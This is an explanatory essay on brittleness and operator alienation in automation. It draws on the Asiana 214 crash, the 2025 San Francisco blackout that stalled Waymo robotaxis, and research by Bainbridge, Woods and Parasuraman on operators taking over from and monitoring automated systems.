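# Brittleness and operator alienation as costs of automation, and whether human-machine teams avoid them

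## What are brittleness and operator alienation, and why are they singled out?

Automation is a machine carrying out a function that a person did or could do, anywhere from sensing a situation to deciding and acting on it. Examples include autopilots, ship navigation systems and the control rooms of paper mills. Organisations adopt automation largely for efficiency, and they often get it. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, report that cargo ships and oil tankers now sail with as few as 8 to 12 crew, compared with the 30 to 40 needed four decades earlier. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, has also found costs, two of which recur. Brittleness means that a system performs well in the situations it was designed or trained for but fails abruptly outside them. An operator is the person who uses, supervises or takes over from the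 automation, and operator alienation is that person's separation from the work. Some researchers in the field propose building machines as members of a team with their operators, hoping to lower both costs and keep the efficiency.

### Dividing the work

In a 1951 work on designing a better air traffic control system, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better (Sheridan, 2014, *Automation as alien*). The field nicknamed this the MABA-MABA list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Designers who follow it give each task to whichever is better at it. Sheridan, an MIT engineer who has worked on automation for decades, considers the list well out of date because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of the attributes Fitts listed as human strengths.

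Updating the entries would not fix the method, because it treats tasks as separable. Lee and Seppelt argue that automating one task changes the ones that remain. When paper mills moved their operators from the plant floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had used to judge the process.

The person is usually left with supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automation, monitoring it and intervening when needed. In the undated essay *Automation*, Sheridan breaks the job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett says that people monitor poorly, citing a 1951 National Research Council report. Sheridan has a similar worry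 about air traffic controllers. If software watches for collisions and alerts the controller only when one threatens, the controller must drop some other task, understand the situation, decide what to do, and radio the aircraft, perhaps without enough time.

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much authority it has over it. Sheridan's 2014 article sets out nine levels, paraphrased below with a note added on what the person still does at each.

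| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | Choose one and carry it out |
| 3 | Ranks the alternatives | Choose one and carry it out |
| 4 | Recommends a single way | Accept or reject it, and act |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation after approval | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Acts unless vetoed within a limited time | Veto in time |
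| 7 | Chooses and acts, and always informs the person | Follow what happens |
| 8 | Chooses and acts, and informs only on request | Ask |
| 9 | Chooses and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

In 2014 Sheridan put the decision aids then reaching controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5. He also took much research to imply that some intermediate level is best, but he named no supporting study in the article. Using a single scale assumes that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this assumption and argues that a good design can offer high levels of both.

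### The crash of Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. In *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents, focuses on a few seconds in which the crew switched off automatic speed control without knowing it.

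The three relevant systems are the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces to raise or lower the nose; the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers; and the flight director, which shows guidance on the pilots' displays. Each has several modes, and a change of mode in one can change the mode of another.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain still in training on the 777, and the captain beside him was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot sat behind them as an observer. The radio beam that normally marks the descent path was out of service, so they flew the approach by eye. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints passages of the accident report that give the sequence of events to fractions of a second.

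Five nautical miles out, the aircraft was about 400 feet above the proper path, and the pilot had to lose height and speed at the same time. The autopilot was holding a chosen rate of descent, and the autothrottle, in speed mode, was holding the airspeed. The pilot had also just entered 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing.

At 11:26:25, at roughly 1,550 feet, the autopilot went into "flight level change" mode. The pilot later could not recall pressing the button, but the NTSB concluded that he had pressed it to descend faster. In this mode the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle supplies the thrust needed to reach the selected altitude. That altitude was now above the aircraft, so the thrust levers began to move forward and the nose came up slightly to start a climb. The aircraft was still descending at about 1,000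 feet per minute when the pilot stepped in.

About three seconds later the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. His override put the autothrottle into "hold" mode, in which its motors have no power and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. The word HOLD appeared at the top of each pilot's display, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three noticed.

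A routine action could still have corrected the error. When the autopilot is disconnected, having both flight directors off at the same time returns the autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. On Flight 214, the monitoring pilot turned off only one. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have held the approach speed of 137 knots, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

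At 500 feet the speed was exactly 137 knots, but still falling. The engines were at idle and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's procedures called for abandoning the landing at this point, but the crew continued. Cox, who investigated the crew's operations for the NTSB, counts 28 seconds in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* from when the speed fell below 137 knots until the monitoring pilot pushed the levers forward. The aircraft hit the wall about seven seconds later.

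### Where the automation did not fit

Cox stresses that the automation worked exactly as designed. Any brittleness must therefore lie in how the situation that arose differed from those the designers had in mind, and it differed in two ways.

The 777 has a feature, which pilots call "wakeup", that engages the autothrottle and adds thrust if the airspeed stays below a minimum for one second. With the flaps set for landing, the minimum is 8 knots below the reference landing speed, which made it 124 knots on this flight. Wakeup works when the autothrottle is off, but not in hold mode, which Boeing created so that a pilot could adjust thrust by hand without first disconnecting the system. That exception is reasonable if the pilot knows he is controlling the thrust, but dangerous if he thinks the autothrottle is controlling it. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls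 after Asiana crash* quotes Cox's estimate that wakeup, had it been available in hold mode, would likely have raised the thrust 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident. The flight data fit his estimate of the timing, since the speed fell from 130 to 122 knots between about 26 and 19 seconds before impact.

The second mismatch is the plainer example. The aircraft had a low-airspeed alert, but according to the NTSB, its designers had built it for cruising flight, where the danger is a stall at high altitude. Near the ground, an alert must also allow for how little height remains and how long the engines take to deliver power. This one sounded at 124 feet, 11 seconds before impact. According to the accident report, that was about the last moment the crew could have climbed away.

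Both cases go further than the definition in *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, a NASA presentation by Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017). The presentation follows Woods and Cook (2006) in calling automation brittle if it operates well in a range of situations but needs a person to handle the boundary conditions. By that definition, a machine that gave ample warning of its limit and handed over smoothly would still be brittle. Brittleness is worse when the machine gives no useful sign that it has reached a limit. Aerospace America reports Pritchett's complaint that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits at all.

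### Where the crew had lost track

Sheridan named the other cost, alienation, in a 1980 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "Computer Control and Human Alienation". When he returned to the subject in 2014, he described users who often do not understand how the automation works or why it is doing what it does, and who do not quite trust it. Yet they admire it and sometimes expect it to know more than it does, which gets them into trouble when conditions are abnormal. Following the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he compared the computer to the golem of Jewish legend because it does what it is programmed to do, whatever its users want or expect.

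Distrust and excessive expectation can both come from not knowing how a system works, which leaves a person with no good basis for either confidence or doubt. The pilot of flight 214 showed both. He told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on, and would resume after a manual override. He likened it to a protection on the Airbus he had flown before. He also said he was not confident in his understanding of the system and needed to study more.

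Some other instructors had the same gap in their knowledge. Investigators described much the same scenario to other Asiana instructors. In the excerpts in Albright, one predicted that the autothrottle would stay in speed mode, one did not know, and two answered correctly. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 said he had learned of the missing protection only in 2012, from an update to Boeing's manual.

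In *Automation*, Sheridan uses "alienation" broadly to include deskilling, mystification, misplaced trust, physical separation from the task, erratic workload, loss of worker control, feeling unproductive, abandonment of responsibility, and even feeling enslaved. He does not sort these, but most fall into two groups that require different evidence.

Detachment is the loss of the awareness and skill needed to understand the process and take it over. Researchers call the awareness part "situation awareness", which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator who no longer follows the process closely enough to intervene well is "out of the loop". Estrangement is the loss of felt control, meaning, motivation or ownership in the work, and is closer to what sociologists have long meant by alienation. Either can occur without the other. One pilot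 may hate watching a panel but still be ready to take over at once, while another may enjoy the easy flight and not know what mode the aircraft is in.

Flight 214 is a case of detachment. According to Cox, none of the three pilots could remember the position of the thrust levers or the engines' power in the last minutes of the approach. On Sheridan's scale, control of thrust had dropped from roughly level 7 to level 1 in about seven seconds, while the crew still assumed level 7. Skill was also a factor. The NTSB's hearing slides, *Operational Factors*, describe an airline policy of using automation as much as possible and a pilot making his first visual approach without a glideslope outside a simulator. The NTSB judged that with more hand flying in training, he would most likely have recognised the falling speed and added power.

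The airline pilot who opens Zuboff's (1981) working paper is an example of estrangement. His job has shrunk to monitoring the computers that make the flight decisions. On a good flight he has nothing to do, and he is bored and angry. That is a cost of automation even if no aircraft crashes.

It is hard to say how much of the accident was due to brittleness or operator alienation. The NTSB gave four crew failures as the probable cause, including the mismanaged descent and the late attempt to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it listed included fatigue, poor communication, weak supervision, and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately.

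### Why these two

Brittleness and alienation are one way of grouping the costs of automation, and others in the field group them differently. Lachter and colleagues list four problems: automation is brittle, it is opaque, people's trust in it is miscalibrated, and operators fall out of the loop. They propose addressing all four by making the automation a teammate. The web page *Pitfalls of Automation* gives a longer list, which it credits to a 1997 talk by Charles Billings, an authority on cockpit automation. Its additions include clumsiness, surprises and "peripheralization", the gradual distancing of operators from the details of an operation.

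| Item on these lists | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Brittle | Brittleness |
| Out of the loop | Detachment |
| Peripheralization | Detachment |
| Opaque | A cause of detachment |
| Miscalibrated trust | Partly detachment |
| Surprise | Between brittleness and detachment |
| Clumsiness | Outside both |

Operators who trust automation too much stop watching it, which can lead to detachment. If they trust it too little, they leave useful automation switched off and mainly lose efficiency.

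Surprise happens when the machine follows its logic but does something the operator didn't expect. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found a probable "automation surprise" on another approach. The aircraft pitched up to capture its path, and the captain, who may not have fully understood the system, then continued the descent in flight level change mode. An event like that requires both the designers' exception and a pilot who doesn't know about it, so it involves both brittleness and operator alienation.

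Clumsy automation, as Lee and Seppelt use the term, makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. For example, a flight management system saves work in level cruise but adds programming during the busy preparation for landing. Sheridan counts erratic workload as alienation. On the narrower definition used above, it is a separate cost, because an operator can be aware, skilled and committed and still have too much to do at the wrong moment. A team design that required a lot of conversation with the machine could make it worse.

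The table omits estrangement because neither NASA's list nor Billings's items, as the web page gives them, include it. Both lists cover performance and safety, so they leave out boredom in a pilot who still flies well.

Brittleness and alienation are worth pairing because each makes the other more harmful. A brittle system needs a competent operator at the edge of its range, but long periods of supervising it can erode that operator's competence. Bainbridge (1983) made this difficulty famous in *Ironies of Automation*. An operator who was always ready could manage the brittleness, and detachment would matter much less for safety if the machine never reached its limits. Estrangement fits this argument less well and is included mainly because it harms the people doing the work.

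### A question that can be tested

In a human-autonomy team, people and machines depend on each other, coordinate towards a shared goal, and can each influence the other. A test of the claimed benefits would compare a team design with the same automation without team features, to see whether the team design reduces both brittleness and operator alienation and how much of the efficiency gain remains.

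A trial of human-machine teaming needs to use the same automation in the team and non-team versions, because a team version with better sensors or algorithms might do well for reasons unrelated to teamwork. Brittleness will show only if the trial includes situations outside the design range, since the two versions may look alike on routine work. Researchers can measure detachment by testing what operators know about the state of the system, how quickly they notice a failure and how well they take over. Loss of skill takes longer to appear than most laboratory sessions last. To measure estrangement, researchers have to ask operators about their work, preferably after they have done it for months.

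Efficiency needs a third condition, the work done by hand, because otherwise there is no gain to preserve. If *E* stands for output per operator, the surviving share of the gain is

(*E*<sub>team</sub> − *E*<sub>manual</sub>) / (*E*<sub>automation</sub> − *E*<sub>manual</sub>).

Suppose one person can handle 10 aircraft by hand, 30 with ordinary automation and 25 with a team design. The team design keeps 15/20, or three quarters, of the gain from ordinary automation. Whether it is worth giving up the other quarter depends on how much the team design reduces brittleness and operator alienation.

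## Why does automation fail in situations its designers did not foresee?

Engineers build automation for as many conditions as they can foresee, but it still encounters some it cannot handle. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues give two reasons in *Human-Automation Teaming*. Sometimes the engineers knew of the condition but found no way to deal with it, so the manual has instructions for the operator to take control. The authors' example is Air France flight 447, an Airbus lost over the Atlantic in 2009, where the autopilot shut off. In other cases the engineers never thought of the condition, so the manual doesn't cover it and the machine may be unable to detect that anything is wrong.

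### The edge of the range

Every system can handle only a limited range of situations. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls this range the envelope of performance and attributes its limits to finite resources and a variable environment. He defines brittleness as a rapid fall or collapse in performance when events push a system past those limits. This adds the speed of the drop to Woods and Cook's 2006 definition.

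Automation near its limits often fails in two phases, a pattern that researchers call decompensation. First the automatic controls compensate for a growing disturbance. Then they reach the limit of what they can correct, and performance collapses. As ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot can hold the aircraft level by applying more and more correction. The flight looks normal to the pilots until the autopilot reaches its limit, so judging the system by its output would not reveal that it was about to fail.

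Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when a surprise challenges its limits. He assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues, and derives ten "proto-theorems" from these assumptions. If both assumptions hold, no set of plans, procedures and automation can cover everything that will happen. In another essay, Woods (2018) adds that a system must have the ability to stretch before the surprise arrives.

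Suppose two emergency call centres each have ten operators and the same average wait. One also has a reserve of office staff trained on the phones, and a supervisor who watches the queue and can call them in. On an ordinary day the two centres perform alike, but the one without the reserve costs less. On the night of a flood, the centre with the reserve brings in its extra staff before the queue gets too long, while the other leaves callers on hold. A manager could not have predicted this from months of records from ordinary days, and would have chosen the centre without the reserve if judging by cost.

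A record without failures doesn't show how reliable a system will be in situations unlike those it has already handled. If a system has handled *n* independent cases without failing, a standard rule of thumb puts its failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 cases without a failure suggest a rate below one in a thousand. That bound applies only if the next case comes from the same mix as the earlier ones.

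Much of a real system's ability to stretch beyond what its designers foresaw comes from people. According to Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post on the theory, operators who face a completely new failure have to improvise, changing the system as they work out what to do. Automation that replaces those people may therefore remove some of that ability, even if it outperforms them in all routine conditions.

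The evidence for the theory is still thin. Moerman (2022) presents a first attempt to test it, a historical case study of the introduction of new trains on a railway, and notes that Woods asked for more empirical work. A case study can show that the theory fits events, but not as easily that a rival theory would fit them worse. The theory also risks circularity, because after any collapse one can say that the system lacked extensibility. It is most useful before a collapse, as a reason to ask what reserve a system has and who would notice it running out.

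### How a case gets missed

The simplest source of brittleness is a rule that leaves out a case. The low-speed protection on Asiana flight 214, for example, did not cover the autothrottle's hold mode. Expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists, can have the same problem. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used one for fault-finding. In an invented example of such work, a pump will not start, and the program asks whether voltage is reaching the motor. The technician measures 12 volts where there should be 24, and answers yes. The program has rules for "voltage" and "no voltage" but none for "too little", so it diagnoses a faulty motor, and the replacement will not start either. The technician could correct the diagnosis, but only by doing more than answering the program's questions.

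A system with complete rules can also fail because it has the wrong goal. Designers usually have to replace what people want with something a machine can calculate, and the two may match only in ordinary circumstances. Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA planning tool that combines several weighted factors to recommend an airport when an aircraft has to divert. One participant was not always sure whether the tool was putting weather, distance or time first, and relied on personal judgement instead.

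The program's recommendation depends heavily on the weights. Suppose airport A scores 0.9 for a quick arrival and 0.3 for its services, while airport B scores 0.4 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on services, A gets 0.54 and B gets 0.70, so the program recommends B. If a passenger is having a stroke, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 may be closer to what the airline wants, and they put A ahead by 0.72 to 0.55. The arithmetic is correct both times, and nothing in the calculation shows that the original weights poorly represent the airline's goal on that flight.

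Missing context causes failures even when the rules and the goal are sound. Battiste and colleagues mention that the driverless cars of the time had significant problems when police officers or flagmen directed traffic. A car that recognizes a green light but not an officer's signal to stop will follow the usual rule and drive on.

Learned systems add a further difficulty. Programmers do not write their rules one by one. A training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit a set of examples, and those examples put no direct constraint on its behaviour elsewhere. A very small model is enough to show the effect. On a dry road, a car's braking distance in metres is roughly the square of its speed in km/h, divided by 180. Suppose a program learns from examples between 30 and 60 km/h and settles on a straight line:

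distance = 0.5 × speed − 10

A straight line fitted to a car's braking distances at 30 and 60 km/h is exact at those two speeds and wrong by at most 1.25 metres between them. At 120 km/h it predicts 50 metres, but the car needs 80 metres to stop.

More testing between 30 and 60 km/h would only have raised everyone's confidence in the program. It produces an answer for 120 km/h as readily as for 45, with no sign that 120 is outside the range it learned from. Large neural networks fit far more complicated curves to far more inputs, which makes it harder to say where the range covered by their training data ends.

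### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person at a screen elsewhere, to confirm it is safe to go. Across the industry such agents give guidance and generally do not steer or brake, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office that draws on answers from seven companies.

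Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxis in the state, this sequence of events.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
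| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders had to move a car twice (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

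Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The Voice of San Francisco explains the difference by noting that some cars must have stopped more than once.

Even the smaller number of cars did harm. SFCTA's summary of a hearing before the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026 lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the supervisors that problems with the cars began almost immediately. That conflicts with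 Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon, unless she was counting from a later, larger power loss.

### Did human confirmation become the bottleneck?

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days of the power cut, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday but sent a spike of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until an agent deals with the request, so when answers came late, cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion.

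A fleet staffed on the assumption that its cars will need help at different times can run short of agents when many need help at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose each car needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. Then about 30 cars need help at any moment, with a standard deviation of about 5, and 70 agents are more than enough. But if 500 of the cars are in a blackout where each needs an agent 15% of the time, those 500 need 75 agents by themselves and the rest of the fleet needs 25 more, so the queue keeps growing.

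The queue's share of the stalling is harder to establish. Waymo told the regulator that not all of the 1,593 stops were at dark signals, and that some came from erratic drivers, congestion and ordinary traffic. If every stop had happened at a different dark signal, the stops would amount to at most 23% of the crossings, so the true share is lower by an unknown amount. Waymo released the count reluctantly. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative declined to give the number at a regulatory conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at the March hearing would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars there were per remote operator. Without response times for each hour, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's account of the bottleneck.

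Waymo's repairs are at least consistent with its diagnosis. The company now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Before that change, a car at a dark junction seems to have had little information about whether one light had failed or a whole district had lost power, which is the kind of missing context described above. Stopping and waiting also served as a substitute for the goal of safety. It is a good substitute when a single car is uncertain, but a bad one when an ambulance is behind that car.

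Waymo and outside experts disagreed about whether the event counted as unforeseen. Waymo called it a novel challenge. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre says it was not an edge case, since California loses power all the time.

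Both descriptions are partly right. The designers had foreseen a dark signal, and Waymo says its approach had worked in smaller outages, but they had not prepared adequately for a large part of the fleet needing help within the same hour. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says it is only now refining them to match its current scale. The brittleness was therefore in the combined system of the fleet and its agents, and tests of one car at one dark junction would have missed it. Success in smaller outages was also weak evidence of how that system would perform in a large one.

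### Will more capable AI outgrow brittleness?

The San Francisco case may be a sign of immature technology. The cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals, and Waymo attributes the stalls to a shortage of human attention. On this view, a better car would need human help less often. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued similarly in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* that giving the vehicles more power to act could have resolved the traffic jams. Waymo also claims that, in ordinary driving in San Francisco, its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do.

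The general argument is that brittleness comes from narrow systems. A machine with a broad understanding of the world could work out what to do in a new case without a rule for it. It might also detect when it could not handle a situation and slow down in time. Each source of brittleness described above would then shrink as the machine improved, because a better model of the world supplies missing context and leaves fewer unfamiliar inputs.

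Even steady improvement, however, leaves a large gap between usual performance and very reliable performance. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate λ per hour, so its probability of completing a *t*-hour job without failure is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. It completes jobs of 0.693/λ hours half the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs jobs about 69 times shorter, or about 0.01/λ hours, and to succeed 99.9% of the time, about 690 times shorter. A system that completes a 69-hour job half the time is therefore fit only for one-hour jobs if the user can accept one failure in a hundred. Halving the failure rate doubles all these lengths but does not change the ratios.

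That calculation favors the machine because it treats failures as independent. The power cut left many cars needing help at once, and cars that run the same software tend to have the same gaps. An excellent average over millions of ordinary miles can still be a poor guide to how the fleet will perform on the worst evening of the year. Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm, because a car that blocks a fire engine may be recorded only as having hit nobody.

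Knowing how often driverless cars need human help per mile, and how fast that number is falling, would settle much of this dispute. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their cars need remote intervention, and all seven refused to disclose it. Their refusal doesn't show whether progress is fast or slow, but it does mean the public cannot check a company's claim that its cars almost never need human help.

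Human help can also fail. The same investigation cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. All the companies had assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. A more capable car might have rejected that advice, so the incident supports giving the machine more judgement about as much as it supports keeping a person involved.

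A more basic objection comes from Woods's theory that every system has limits, however capable it is, because resources are finite and the world keeps changing. This is probably true, but a limit matters much less if the system meets it once in a century than if it does so every winter. The objection is stronger once it includes how organisations respond to a more capable system: they use it in more places, put more of it on the road and keep fewer people in reserve. Waymo's confirmation requests suited a small fleet, but the fleet grew because it was successful, and then reached a limit that a small fleet could not have reached. A system's exposure to situations it can't handle can therefore grow along with its capability, and may grow faster.

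An earthquake would be a more severe test than a blackout because it could knock out the power, the mobile network and parts of the road at once. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. The companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling off to the side, if they cannot contact an agent in time. His office pointed out that this assumes a car can get off the road without the agent's guidance. Waymo's new blackout marker would help little if the road were blocked or the network were down.

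Greater capability appears to widen the range of situations a system can handle and to make failures rarer, which in a car can save lives. But when failures are rarer, operators get less practice at handling them. To cure brittleness in Woods's sense, a system would need to detect early that it is approaching its limits and have extra capacity to call on when it reaches them, rather than just perform better on average. Waymo's alert for surging requests provides early detection for one kind of event. As for extra capacity, the company told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many people it had added.

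## Why do operators struggle to take over when automation fails?

When automation reaches its limits, a person often has to take over at short notice. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation leaves that person badly prepared. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators run continuous processes from a control room, and drew on other people's studies rather than running her own experiment. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument in flight simulators and, more recently, in clinics.

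### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators get the rest. Nobody chose these tasks to suit people's strengths, and the designer may have given little thought to helping operators do them. The tasks are essentially monitoring the automation and taking control when something goes wrong.

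Taking control requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, operators mainly lose their feel for how much to adjust and when. Someone heating a tank by hand may open the steam valve too far, see the temperature overshoot, and then close the valve too far. An operator who has only watched the process for months may do the same, and he cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or his own handling caused the overshoot. He is also probably taking over because something is already wrong, so the job requires a better operator than average.

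Operators need knowledge to diagnose the fault, and that knowledge also fades. People recall most easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching without practical exercises would not replace this experience. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire.

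The operator must also know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm, as the crew of Asiana flight 214 did, has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge called monitoring impossible. Citing vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, she said that even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

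Even an operator who never tired would struggle to check the computer's work. Organisations install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that a human takeover is sometimes the wrong plan. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

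### Losing track of the situation

An operator with intact skills can still respond slowly after losing track of what is going on. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes a study in which an expert system automated a navigation task, then failed, leaving people to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

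Automation may lower operators' awareness because they stop paying attention, because the machine gives them different feedback, or because they take in information passively instead of working with it. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the move from active to passive processing was the most likely cause in their experiment. They also found that how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

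Driving gives a simple example of passive processing. A driver who plans a route from a map has to work out which roads connect and what to do if one is closed. A driver who follows spoken directions does none of that work. If the directions stop halfway, that driver may not even know which way is north, while the one who used the map would have a rough plan to fall back on. On this account, showing operators more information will not be enough if they have no reason to think about it.

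The experiment provides weaker evidence about why decisions slowed down. Researchers can directly assign people a level of automation but not a level of awareness, so the link between low awareness and slow decisions is a correlation. Some delay might occur even in someone who knew exactly what was happening. Bainbridge cites a comment by Ephrath and Young that people need time to shift from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to do it.

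### Checking automation that seems to work

Human-factors researchers call it "complacency" when operators check automation too little because it seems to be working. MITRE's *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency* (2021) includes a definition that refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It is hard to show that an operator's assumption was unjustified and not just unlucky.

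*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

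The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. In some conditions it stayed constant, either high or low, and in others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those working with variable reliability.

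The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was. This suggests the problem came more from how they divided their attention between tasks than from an inability to monitor.

It also makes Bainbridge's word "impossible" look too strong, though it doesn't refute her. The sessions lasted only half an hour, the limit she gave. An experiment also needs enough malfunctions to measure, so it cannot reproduce a plant where malfunctions are months apart.

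Giving the operator nothing else to do could prevent this kind of complacency, but it would defeat much of the purpose of automating, which is often to free people for other work. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by a committee of the US National Academies, lists a "multitasking effect", in which automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention elsewhere. Freeing people for other work can therefore both improve efficiency and worsen monitoring.

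Checking less may even be sensible. Suppose missing a malfunction is 1,000 times as bad as spending the attention needed for one check. If *p* is the chance that a check finds a malfunction in time to prevent that harm, checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above 1 in 1,000. Better automation lowers *p*, so a rational operator would check less often. To show complacency in the critical sense, a researcher would have to show that people check less than the odds and stakes justify, not just that they detect fewer malfunctions.

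Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. The review reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. A person with this bias may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, so telling operators to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much.

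### Which flying skills fade

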